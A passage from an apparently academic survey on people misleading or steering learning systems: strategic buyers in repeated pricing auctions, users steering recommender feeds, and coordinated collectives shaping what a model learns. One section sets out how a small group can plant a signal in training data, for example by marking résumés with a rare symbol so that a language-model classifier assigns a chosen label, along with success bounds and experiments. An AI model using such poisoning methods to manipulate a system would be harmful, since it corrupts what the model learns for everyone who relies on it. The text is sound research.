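A buyer who ignores the future accepts, since paying 0.8 for something worth 1 is a gain of 0.2. A buyer who looks ahead also weighs the second round. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is the value of a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. It is below 1 for a buyer who is impatient, or who may no longer be around. Accepting both times is worth $0.2+0.2\gamma$. Refusing once and then paying 0.4 is worth $0.6\gamma$. Refusing is better when

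$$0.6\gamma>0.2+0.2\gamma,\qquad\text{that is, when }\gamma>0.5.$$

The refusal is a strategic misreport because it makes the seller believe that the item is worth less than 0.8 to the buyer. It also reduces the seller's total revenue from 1.6 to 0.4. With more rounds, the buyer has more reason to refuse. If the price stayed at 0.8 or 0.4 forever, a buyer would need a discount factor of only 1/3 to gain by refusing.

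Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed studied this problem in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) because of the exchanges that sell advertising space on web pages. Many of their auctions have a single bidder, so only the seller's minimum keeps the price up. The same advertiser may buy thousands of slots a day, and can work out that turning some down will lower later minimums. If each slot went to a different advertiser, and prices depended only on what earlier advertisers did, nobody would have a reason to lie. The incentive comes from meeting the same learner again, as somebody with a personal feed also does.

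Standard learning algorithms do badly against such a buyer, and the usual way of judging them hides it. The usual test compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned given the buyer's actual answers. If the buyer refuses everything above 0.1, the best fixed price in hindsight is 0.1, and an algorithm that quickly learns to charge 0.1 passes. In fact, the faster it learns, the sooner the buyer gets the low price. Amin and colleagues therefore measure *strategic regret*, which compares the revenue with what the seller could have earned from an honest buyer. (It is a loss to the learner, unlike the regret defined earlier, which is a person's gain from lying.) For a buyer who always values the item at $v$, strategic regret over $T$ rounds is

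$$Tv-\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the price in round $t$ and $a_t$ is 1 if the buyer accepts it and 0 otherwise. A seller has learned successfully if this grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### When a seller can learn from a patient buyer

The seller's loss depends on the buyer's *horizon* $T_\gamma$, the sum of the weights the buyer gives to all the rounds. Over a long series, it is about $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the buyer's discount factor, so a factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 rounds and 0.99 gives 100. Amin and colleagues prove that for any pricing rule there is some buyer against whom the strategic regret is at least $T_\gamma/12$. If the buyer doesn't discount the future at all, $T_\gamma$ equals the number of rounds $T$, and the seller keeps losing a fixed share of revenue no matter how long the series lasts.

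The seller can still discover what the buyer would pay. If it set every price at random, the buyer would have no reason to lie, and the seller would soon have a good estimate. But the seller could not profit from the estimate, because a patient buyer changes their answers once prices depend on them.

A simple rule works against an impatient buyer. The seller starts at the highest possible price, lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, and keeps it fixed after the first acceptance. The small cuts matter because they leave the buyer little to gain from each further refusal. Amin and colleagues show that the rule's strategic regret grows no faster than $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, their recommended cut is about 1% per refusal. A buyer with a value of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 would do best to refuse nine times and accept a price of about 0.91, and the seller would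 lose about 9% of the possible revenue.

The same paper gives a phased pricing rule for buyers whose value varies from round to round. In each phase, the seller tries every price on a list for a while, then charges whichever one earned most. The long trials make the estimates more accurate. They also discourage lying, because a buyer who wants to distort the results must turn down many good offers.

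Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, proved that if a rule only lowers its price until the first acceptance, its regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, even with honest buyers. Their alternative searches much faster but repeats each refused price for several rounds before trying a lower one, so a buyer who lies must go without the item for all of those rounds. In the endless version of the example, with prices of 0.8 and 0.4, a seller facing a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 has to ask 0.8 for 11 rounds before going down to 0.4 to make refusing unprofitable. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 110 rounds. An honest buyer who values the item at 0.5 has to wait just as long, though both sides would gain from a sale at 0.4.

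*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) describes a rule that never lowers its price. Buyers therefore can't earn a discount by refusing, although a refusal may still delay an increase. If the buyer's discounting meets some mild conditions, the rule's regret grows in proportion to $\log\log T$, the slowest growth possible even against honest buyers. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, while $\log\log T$ is less than 5.

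Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, drew a general principle from this line of work: a learner that reacts slowly gives people less reason to mislead it. If no answer affects the learner's choices for the next $D$ rounds, a person who discounts the future has little to gain from a lie now. When the payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, a delay of

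$$D=T_\gamma\log\frac{T_\gamma}{\delta}$$

rounds ensures that nobody will give up more than $\delta$ in any round to influence later ones. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, that is about 70 rounds. The delay need not be wasted. Their pricing rule asks one test price, then sells at a price low enough for the buyer to accept while it waits to use the answer. The safe price rises as the seller learns more, so waiting costs less and less.

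The table leaves out constant factors and assumes that the buyer's value is fixed.

| Source | What the seller does | Growth of strategic regret |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | lowers the price after each refusal, then holds it | $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$ |
| Mohri and Muñoz Medina | repeats a refused price before lowering it | $T_\gamma\log T\log\log T$ |
| Drutsa | never lowers the price | $\log\log T$, for a given pattern of discounting |
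| Haghtalab and colleagues | waits before using an answer | $\log T+T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$ |
| Lower limit for any rule | | $T_\gamma+\log\log T$ |

Under the later rules, a seller loses almost no extra revenue when the series of rounds is long, but still loses some because the buyer is patient. The seller also needs some idea of how patient its buyers are to choose the right delay. Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this requirement by running several copies of the search with different delays and combining the results, which adds a modest loss.

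*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) calls this pessimistic result the No Learning Theorem and shows that it is partly a feature of the standard pricing problem. In some other settings, a learner can do well against people who are fully strategic and exactly as patient as the learner. This is encouraging for preference learning, where the two sides' interests usually conflict less than a buyer's and a seller's.

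Other results show what a learner loses by misjudging people's reactions. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) considers sellers who must treat two groups fairly, and buyers who gradually learn how fair the prices are. Fair pricing rules that ignore this learning have regret that grows in proportion to $T$, so the loss never fades. *SALE* (2026) studies a seller who doesn't know how costly it is for buyers to distort their reports. The seller can estimate this cost, and learn how much misleading is going on, from the records of returning buyers, who have the most reason to mislead. The regret from this estimation doubles if returning buyers become half as common.

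### Who moves first

Whichever side adapts more slowly has to anticipate how the other will respond. If an email provider leaves its spam filter in place for months, spammers study it and write whatever gets through. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them, and they need emails that will do well after the filter has been retrained. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) call the slower side the *leader*, because it commits to a choice and the other side adapts. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a learner that updates much more slowly than the people it judges ends up with the best result available to a learner who leads. When the learner updates much faster than the people do, the people become the leaders.

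Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who used this lead. The drivers logged off together so that the company's fast pricing system would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on.

The buyer's lead hurt the seller in the two-round pricing example, but such a lead can also help both sides. Suppose a school predicts applicants' ability by multiplying a test score by a weight $\theta$. Applicants can inflate their scores by any amount $\mu$ up to 2, and each gains $\mu\theta$ by doing so. The school's best weight is $1/(1+\mu^2)$, which is 1 when no one inflates and falls as applicants inflate more.

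If the school fixes the weight for the year, everyone inflates by the full 2, so the school's best weight is 0.2. Applicants gain 0.4 each, and the school's extra loss from the inflation, by Zrnic and colleagues' formula, is also 0.4. If the school adjusts the weight every day, applicants know that more inflation will bring a lower weight. Inflating by $\mu$ gains them $\mu/(1+\mu^2)$, which is greatest at $\mu = 1$. The weight is then 0.5, applicants gain 0.5 each, and the school's extra loss falls to 0.25. If the limit on inflation is 1 or less, the order of moves makes no difference in this model.

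The result rests on two simplifications. The first is that everyone inflates by the same amount and the school in the model can't just subtract it. Zrnic and colleagues also study a classifier in which only people with the unfavourable label inflate, so subtraction wouldn't solve the problem. Even then, neither side is ever worse off when the people lead. The second simplification, that the applicants act as one player, is harder to remove. If a thousand applicants each inflated by 1, any one of them could inflate by 2 and gain 1 instead of 0.5, with almost no effect on the weight. Restraint benefits only a group that can coordinate, or someone whose own data largely determine the rule they face.

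A designer can't simply choose the fastest or slowest update schedule. Slow updates make honesty more attractive to a patient buyer, but they also leave a spam filter out of date. The designer also has to know how quickly people adapt, because a schedule is only fast or slow relative to that.

### People who learn as they go

Most of these results assume that people can work out their best response, at least in the long run. Theories of people who learn by trial and error are less developed. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* explains that results on repeated games don't carry over directly to classification, because the changes a person can make differ from round to round. The usual measure of how well someone has learned to play a game also needs rethinking. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) observes that most earlier models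 stop after one rule and one response. It also cites research in which classification suffers less the more people rely on copying each other.

Looking ahead can also make honest improvement more attractive than deception. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models people who pass through a series of levels, each harder and more rewarding than the last, and who can either improve or merely game the test at each one. Imagine that the language school has three levels, that coaching for each test costs 0.5, and that lessons which prepare a student for all three cost 1. A student who thinks only about the first test buys coaching, but one who plans to take all three saves 0.5 by learning the language.

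## Do users of recommender systems change their behaviour to steer them?

The buyer who refused a good price was bargaining with a seller, who would lose whatever the buyer saved. A listener and a music service usually both benefit when the service learns what the listener enjoys, so it is less obvious why the listener would mislead it.

Cen and colleagues discuss several ways honest behaviour can lead to poor recommendations. The service may sort people into a few types, none of which fits the user. What the user wants may depend on something the service can't observe, such as whether they are shopping for everyday clothes or for a special occasion. Or one click may bring too much of the same thing, as the Facebook user who avoided an interesting post feared. Users in these positions mislead the service about one item to get a better feed overall.

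### The cat video

In each of $T$ rounds, a platform recommends an item $Z_t$ and the user responds with some behaviour $B_t$, such as watching it, liking it or skipping it. The response gives the user a payoff $U(Z_t,B_t)$. In these terms, a naive user chooses

$$B_t=\arg\max_{B}\,U(Z_t,B).$$

A strategic user chooses a policy $\pi$, a plan for how to respond to each item, that gives the highest expected total if the algorithm works as they believe:

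$$\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\Big].$$

If there is just one round, both do the same thing.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes an Instagram user who comes across a cat video. The user would enjoy it, but expects that watching it will fill the feed with cats, and likes many other kinds of video better. Suppose that a cat video is worth 1 to this user, that a varied feed is worth an average of 1.5 per video, and that the user expects to see ten videos in all. Watching the cat video leads to ten cat videos, worth 10 in total, while skipping it gives nothing for the first video and 13.5 for the other nine. At these values, skipping is better for anyone who expects to see more than three videos.

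If the user believes that the algorithm counts only likes, they can do even better by watching the cat without liking it, which is worth 14.5. The same person, with the same opinion of cats, can therefore leave quite different records, depending on what they believe, rightly or wrongly, about the algorithm and how long they expect to use it.

In the pricing games, a seller could discourage lies by waiting before it used an answer, but a delay may not discourage users of recommender systems. In the 2023 model, Cen and colleagues assume that users think about how a platform will use their data but not when, and care only about the feed they end up with, so a delay makes no difference to them.

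### Ten minutes with a music player

The model predicts that strategic users will behave differently if their beliefs about the algorithm change or if they start to expect future recommendations. Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online to test both predictions. They excluded people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in very extreme ways, and analysed the other 657.

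Each participant spent two five-minute sessions with a music player that the researchers had built. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead in it. The player chose songs at random from 196 hits in 16 genres. This removed a feedback loop found on real services, where people who behave differently soon hear different songs, which changes their behaviour again.

Half of the participants read that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the first session, everyone read instructions to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, some participants read that the algorithm would now rely more on likes and dislikes, others read that it would rely more on how long they listened to each song, and the rest read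 nothing new about it. The resulting six groups differed only in what they had read.

The researchers registered five outcomes in advance. The table gives the average effects in the second session. The first two columns of results compare participants with those who learned nothing about the algorithm, and the last compares them with those who expected no recommendations.

| Outcome | Read that likes matter | Read that listening time matters | Expected recommendations |
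|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | no clear effect | no clear effect | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | no clear effect | no clear effect | +6.9 |
| Average listening time (log) | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.2 |
| Variation in listening time (log) | −0.2 (p = 0.06) | +0.2 (p = 0.06) | −0.3 |

People who read that likes matter gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, and people who read that listening time matters gave 6.4, a ratio of about 1.8 (1.9 in the paper's abstract). The effect on listening time was less clear. People who read that listening time matters varied it more from song to song, as they would if they stayed longer on favourites and cut other songs short, but this effect just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

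Expecting recommendations changed all five outcomes. Participants who expected them moved through the songs faster and rated more songs. They seem to have given up some enjoyment in the session to give the algorithm more data. The extra ratings came mainly from people who used music services more than once a week (4.7 extra, compared with 1.5 for the others), who presumably had the most to gain from good recommendations.

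### Were they only pleasing the experimenter?

Participants who read that likes matter may have pressed the like button because they thought the researchers wanted them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues reply that a demand effect can't easily explain what happened when people expected recommendations. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, and it didn't say which actions the algorithm would use. Yet the description affected even clicks on the pause and back buttons, which no instruction mentioned. People under 35 who expected recommendations also made 5.6 more fast skips than those who didn't, while for older people the difference was 1.3. A general wish to be helpful would hardly affect younger people's skipping so much more.

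Another of their arguments is weaker. They point out that people who read about listening time used the like button less, though their instructions never mentioned the button. But a participant who was eager to help might well also stop using a button that no longer seemed to count.

One result also fits the strategic account poorly. If people use information about an algorithm to get better recommendations, the information should matter more to those who expect recommendations than to those who don't, but the study found no clear sign that it did. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants carried over assumptions from real services, such as the idea that likes count most. That may be right, but then habit would explain the response to the information about as well as foresight does. How people behaved when they expected recommendations is better evidence of foresight.

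Neither result shows that anybody misreported a preference. A listener who sincerely rates twice as many songs to influence the algorithm has changed their behaviour, but has also given the algorithm better data. To identify misreports, the researchers would have needed to know what each person really thought of each song.

In the survey that followed, some participants did describe misreporting their preferences. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like anyway, because they loved the band and wanted more punk. "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm," they explained. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed, to avoid a feed full of similar ones. Some kept several accounts or used private browsing, and one would leave the room while videos played, to be "purposefully unpredictable".

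About 47% of participants described doing something of this kind on real platforms, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough. The question, which asked whether people ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it and gave examples, may have prompted some to say yes. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten runs, and the 47% is the average across runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

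The ten-minute laboratory session also left out much of what happens on a real platform. Participants read a description of the algorithm, whereas most users have to guess how theirs works. The songs didn't change in response to what participants did, so they couldn't learn that a tactic was useless and drop it. The study compares group averages, so it can't show how many people acted strategically. It also doesn't show whether steering would have improved their recommendations.

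### Evidence from real feeds

More recent work adds to the evidence that people try to steer real platforms. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who choose whom to follow and what to share so that their feed will match their identity. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people saw, which usually takes a coordinated group.

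Steering can work only if the recommender learns from behaviour that people adopt temporarily. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a large randomised field experiment, suggests that a real recommender does. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from this, and the changes in their feeds and engagement persisted after the campaign ended. These users weren't trying to steer the recommender, but if a temporary campaign can have a lasting effect on a feed, a user who keeps skipping cat videos on purpose probably can too.

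### Why minority tastes get exaggerated

Suppose a video service shows each new user one video and then ten more, which are either all sport or all folk music. Most users like sport, and a minority like folk. The first video is a comedy sketch that both groups enjoy. A folk fan who watches it gets 1 unit of enjoyment, but the service can't tell them from a sports fan. Since there are more sports fans, it sends ten sports videos, which are worth nothing to the folk fan. If folk fans skip such sketches, the service will learn to send folk music to people who skip them. A folk fan who skips the sketch then gives up 1 unit of enjoyment and gets ten videos worth 1 unit each.

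If the first video is instead a folk song that this fan dislikes, they should sit through it, because the service would classify anyone who skipped it as a sports fan. The service's records will wrongly suggest that folk fans hate comedy and love every folk song.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, find both habits in a more general model. A platform announces how it will use people's behaviour, shows new users a mixture of content, and then recommends more, assuming that they watched what they liked. In the paper's main example, majority users watch exactly what they like. Minority users watch everything aimed at their group, including items they don't enjoy, and skip all mainstream content, although they like most of it. They accept a worse start because they care enough about future recommendations.

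In this model, the distortion arises because the platform has to infer each user's tastes from only a small amount of their behaviour. There is no conflict of interest, because the platform and its users have the same objective.

Exaggeration also harms other members of the same group. If most folk fans watch nothing but folk, the service learns this pattern, and a fan who watches an occasional comedy is more likely to be shown sport. In a model with two groups, Haupt and colleagues prove that each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the other members behaved naturally, but no member can bring this about alone. In some cases, a service that ignored everyone's behaviour and showed only mainstream videos would serve people almost as well without anyone having to exaggerate.

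Haupt and colleagues also surveyed 100 American TikTok users, who were older than the app's users in general. Nearly 60 said they acted to influence their future feed. About three in ten said they would have watched different things in a private mode that recorded nothing, some because of embarrassment and others because they didn't want to clog their feeds. When asked which of several videos they would watch if they wanted to see less make-up content, most chose American football in one version of the question and weightlifting in another. More than half explained such choices by traditional ideas about men and women. They were trying to steer the feed by behaving like a certain type of person, as minority users do in the model. But the survey didn't compare people with minority and majority tastes, so it doesn't show whether minorities really bear more of the burden.

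The paper considers three remedies, each with a drawback. The platform can treat the minority as larger than it appears in the data, so that folk fans have less need to exaggerate, but it will then recommend folk music to more sports fans. It can promise to ignore mainstream videos when it makes recommendations, so that everyone can watch them freely, but it then loses evidence of people's tastes. Or it can choose the first videos more carefully, but the videos people enjoy most, such as the comedy sketch, may reveal the least about who is watching.

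### Old data and new algorithms

Whether steering helps or harms a platform depends largely on what the platform does with the data. Cen and colleagues show this with a service that sorts viewers into only three groups: those who watch horror, those who watch comedy, and those who watch both. Suppose it has 100 films of each genre, and a viewer enjoys 80 of the horror films and 10 of the comedies. If the viewer clicks on everything they enjoy, the service classifies them as watching both, and they enjoy only 45% of what it recommends. If they never click on a comedy, the service recommends only horror films, and they enjoy 80% of them. The service also gains, because it earns money from clicks.

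Cen and colleagues prove that in their version of this example, the platform never does worse with a strategic user than with a naive one, as long as it keeps the same algorithm. The same is true whenever the user and the platform want exactly the same thing, and it can be true when their interests only partly agree, such as when the platform wants any clicks and the user wants to click only on what they like. The strategic user in effect expresses their tastes in a form that a crude system can handle.

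The translation becomes misleading when the platform reuses the data for another purpose. Suppose it considers a filter for offensive content that would remove the 80 horror films this viewer enjoys and the 90 comedies they don't. The log contains no clicks on the 30 films that are left, so the platform expects to lose this viewer's clicks. But ten of those films are comedies the viewer has wanted to watch all along. With the good horror films gone, the viewer no longer has a reason to avoid clicking on comedies, and the service will soon recommend the ten they enjoy. The numbers are contrived, but Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can predict its current results correctly and still expect a change to make them worse when it would make them better.

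Even when two algorithms are nearly identical, data from one can give an almost completely wrong forecast for the other if users have certain preferences, however detailed the platform's picture of its users. If users are naive, by contrast, a sufficiently detailed picture makes the forecast as accurate as the platform likes. Testing a new algorithm live avoids forecasting from old data, but the results can also be misleading. Cen and colleagues point out that people may click "like" more often under a new algorithm because they dislike its recommendations and are trying to correct them.

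A more detailed picture of users can make things worse. The horror fan gets a good feed because the service mistakes them for someone who watches only horror. If the service adds a fourth type of viewer that matches the fan's clicks more closely but comes with a worse feed, the fan has to behave even less naturally to avoid being classified as that type, and the service can lose clicks.

Cen and colleagues advise platforms to give users less reason to steer. Offering several feeds lets people show what mood they are in, and an easy way to complain lets them correct a mistake without faking their clicks. But a platform can be strategyproof, meaning that users have no reason to steer it, and still serve them badly. A service that recommends only videos everyone hates is strategyproof, because ignoring them all is both the honest response and the best one. Cen and colleagues therefore call a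 platform trustworthy only if it is strategyproof and users who behave naturally get at least a stated level of benefit.

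## How far can a coordinated group steer what a system learns?

On a strategyproof platform, no user can gain by lying alone, but several users may still gain by lying together. Suppose three flatmates share a playlist, and a learner scores jazz, folk and metal from 0 to 9 to decide how much of each to include. One flatmate wants 9 for jazz and 0 for the rest, another wants the same for folk, and the third wants the same for metal. The learner sets each genre's score to the median of the three reports. If everyone is honest, each genre gets one report of 9 and two of 0, so every median is 0 and the playlist is empty.

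No flatmate can fix this alone. The median for jazz stays at 0 whatever the jazz lover reports. The rule is strategyproof if people want the settings to be as close as possible to their ideal, because lying about a genre either leaves its median unchanged or moves it away from what the liar wants. But if all three report 3 for every genre, every median becomes 3, and each flatmate's straight-line distance from their ideal falls from 9 to about 7.3.

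A rule is *group-strategyproof* if no group can lie in a way that leaves every member better off than if they had all been honest, whatever people outside the group report. (A stricter version also rules out lies that help some members and hurt none.) A strategyproof rule has to meet this condition only for groups of one. Some rules for fitting a model to reported numbers meet it for groups of any size, but the playlist rule doesn't.

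Having many participants doesn't solve the problem either. One person who exaggerates hardly moves the average of a thousand reports, but 200 people who want 8 and all report 10 raise it by 0.4.

### Planting and erasing signals

Strategic classification studies a firm that plans for people's responses. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) instead studies a *collective* that plans for the firm's response. A collective is a group of people who coordinate their data to change what a learner does. The firm trains a classifier $f$ to predict a label from a person's features, and the collective is a random share $\alpha$ of the people who supply the data.

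To *plant a signal*, the collective chooses a mark and a target label $y^*$, and tries to make the classifier give that label to anything with the mark. Freelancers might put an unusual dash in their résumés, for example, and all label themselves as database administrators. If $g(x)$ is a person's data with the mark added, the collective's success is

$$S(\alpha)=\Pr_{x\sim P_0}\big[f(g(x))=y^*\big],$$

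where $P_0$ is the ordinary data. This is the chance that a random person would get the target label by adding the mark. If the classifier always picks the likeliest label for the features it sees, then

$$S(\alpha)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi\,\Delta.$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of ordinary data that already has the mark. The *suboptimality gap* $\Delta$ is the largest lead that any other label has over $y^*$ in ordinary data with the mark.

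Suppose 50 of 10,000 résumés belong to the collective, so $\alpha$ is 0.005. Suppose also that one in 10,000 ordinary résumés already has the mark and that $\Delta$ is 0.5. The bound is then $1-199\times0.0001\times0.5$, or about 99%. A group this small is enough because the classifier is trained on 50 marked résumés from the collective and about one from anybody else, so nearly everything it learns about the mark comes from the collective.

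If 2% of ordinary résumés had the mark, there would be 199 of them, and their most common label could outnumber the target label by about 100. The collective's 50 résumés couldn't close that gap, and the bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee a 90% success rate, the collective would need to control 909 of the 10,000 résumés if it used this common mark, but only 5 if it used the rare one.

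People can often change their features but not their labels. In that case, only members who already have the target label add the mark. This works less well than changing both, especially if the label is rare. If every kind of ordinary résumé has at least a 10% chance of the target label, the guarantee in the first example falls from 99% to 82%.

Hardt and colleagues tested both strategies on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model to predict ten IT skills and edited the collective's résumés themselves, inserting a rare dash-like symbol after every 20 words. When they also changed the labels, the collective reliably controlled the prediction with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. Without changing labels, it needed about 10% of the résumés in the target class, or between 1% and 5% of all résumés. Even then, it could get the target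 skill onto the model's list but not reliably into first place. Both strategies worked better the longer the model had trained, so a firm that trains its model more to improve it may also make it easier to steer.

A collective can also try to *erase* a signal, so that the classifier ignores something. Video makers might want a platform to stop using the length of their videos, for example. Each member leaves their features alone and reports the label that would be likeliest if the classifier didn't know the length. Let $\tau$ be the average, over all videos, of the most that knowing the length changes any label's probability. The bound is then

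$$S(\alpha)\;\ge\;1-\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\tau.$$

Even if $\tau$ is only 0.05, a 90% guarantee requires half the population to take part. Erasing a signal is harder than planting one because the group has to overcome all the ordinary data that supports the signal, whereas it can plant one using a mark that hardly anybody uses. The members also need to know how labels and features are related in the whole population, which they can estimate by pooling their data.

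### One song in the right place

A recommender has no label for members to change, but they can change the order of songs in a playlist to similar effect. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who wanted a streaming service to recommend a new song. They took a model that the streaming company Deezer had used and trained it on the Spotify Million Playlist Dataset, which holds playlists that American users made between 2010 and 2017. The model learns which songs tend to follow which and suggests how to continue a playlist.

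Each simulated fan added the song to one playlist and changed nothing else. Small groups did best by putting it right after the playlist's least popular song. Nearly half of the songs in the dataset appear only once, so a single placement can be most of the model's data on what follows a rare song. Larger groups did better by putting the song just before popular songs, where they had enough members to compete with existing patterns.

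The researchers measured *amplification*, which is the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song divided by the share of playlists that the fans had changed. When fans changed 0.025% of the playlists, or about 250, amplification reached 25. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 60 playlists.) The model therefore recommended the song for about 0.6% of test playlists, 40 times as often as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. A group of about this size achieved nothing by putting the song at random positions. When fans changed 2% of the playlists using the strategy for larger groups, amplification was about 10, so the model recommended the song for about a fifth of test playlists.

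Fans would need to know which songs are unpopular across the whole service. Public stream counts from 2024 were a good substitute, even though the playlists were much older. Using these counts, a group with 1% of the playlists got over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1% got about half.

Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the recommendations it gained replaced a song that the listener would have wanted. The displaced songs came from artists at all levels of popularity, and no other song lost nearly as much as the promoted one gained. But only one group was using the strategy. If many fan clubs used it, their songs would compete for the same recommendations.

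### Rivals, mistakes and free riders

Rival groups can undermine each other. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups that wanted different labels. Groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time when acting alone could drop to about 25% when both acted. In one case, both did badly even though they used different symbols, perhaps because the model treated the symbols as similar.

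*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to such cases by subtracting a second penalty. This penalty grows with the size of the groups that want other labels and with how often their data carry the same mark. If an equally large rival group puts the same mark on all its data but wants another label, the penalty is 1 and the guarantee disappears.

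A later paper by the same team, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), compares groups of equal size. Groups that share a mark and a label succeed or fail like one large group, but if their marks don't overlap, each can rely only on its own members. In a simulation, four groups together controlled 40% of the data and used the same marks. When they were of similar size and wanted the same label, their average guaranteed success was 97%, but when they wanted different labels it was close to zero.

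Members' mistakes can also make a group less effective. In *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), some members used the wrong symbol and reported a random label. In a group with 0.5% of the résumés, these mistakes could cut success from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group half that size with 10% of members making mistakes did better than the full-sized group with 40% making them. The larger group still had more members following the instructions (0.3% of all résumés against 0.225%), so the mistakes seem to have done harm as well as wasting effort. Mistakes in the text alone reduced success much less.

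Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that the learning algorithm also affects how far a group can steer a system. Differentially private training, which limits how much one person's data can affect a model, can impede a collective, according to research cited by Battiloro and colleagues.

People also have to want to join. Hardt and colleagues adapt a classic economic model in which taking part costs $c$ and people who stay out still get a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit. Joining pays only if

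$$S(\alpha)-c>\gamma S(\alpha),\qquad\text{that is, if } S(\alpha)>\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the cost is 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, the collective must succeed more than half the time before joining is worthwhile. Once the collective is large enough to do that, everyone has a reason to join. But a fan who ignores the playlist campaign enjoys the singer's success just as much as one who takes part, so $\gamma$ is close to 1 and self-interest alone will hardly ever get the campaign started.

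### Majority users who help a minority

Some people take part for others' benefit. Fedorova and colleagues model majority users who give high ratings to a niche item they don't care about, so that the platform will recommend it to people who do. To save computation, the recommender in their model keeps only the strongest patterns in users' ratings. The ratings of a small group with unusual tastes form a weak pattern, so the recommender drops it and shows the group popular items instead. If enough majority users rate one niche item highly, the pattern becomes strong enough to keep. But if they rate it too highly, the recommender will classify them as niche fans and make their own recommendations worse.

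The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the niche item's fans gain and nobody loses. The platform gains too if it profits from engagement, even when the users intend their campaign as a protest against it. The main proof assumes that the majority and minority like completely different items, and that the niche item's fans like nothing else.

Fedorova and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in a simulation with data from Goodreads, a website for readers. They trained a language model on the histories of 85,238 users to recommend young-adult books. In the altered data, 80% of the users who liked the most popular books also added a book by one of ten neglected authors to their shelves. Before the change, the model recommended these authors' books to 7% to 58% of the test readers who wanted them, depending on the author. Afterwards the range was 90% to 100%, while overall accuracy fell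 by at most 0.2%. These percentages come from only 10 to 26 test readers per author. 80% participation is also very high for people who gain nothing themselves, although the researchers expect that smaller groups would still help.

### What organised groups have done

Organised groups have influenced real platforms, but mostly in ways that are harder to measure. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spent two years observing 43 organisers from 12 fan clubs in China. The organisers develop theories about how a platform's algorithm works, test them, and tell other fans what to do. Millions of fans take part but have little say in the strategy. This hierarchy helps with the coordination problems that hurt the simulated groups.

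Platforms have changed their systems in response to coordinated fans. In December 2020 the Chinese social network Weibo moved entertainment to a separate trending list, after fans had repeatedly pushed celebrities above public news. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to raise their idols' rankings. Xiao and colleagues also describe activists who upvoted posts about Donald Trump on Reddit in 2018 until Google associated his image with the word "idiot".

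Like the ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, DoorDash drivers organised a campaign, #DeclineNow, which inspired a mathematical model of collective action. TikTok users have organised to boost books by marginalised authors, and their movement inspired the Goodreads simulation.

These cases show that large groups can coordinate and that platforms change their rules in response. They don't confirm the small percentages from the résumé and playlist experiments, because nobody measured what share of users it took to move a ranking. A chart that counts plays is also a simpler target than a trained model. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found no sign in their playlist data that fans were already using strategies like theirs.

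### Voice or manipulation?

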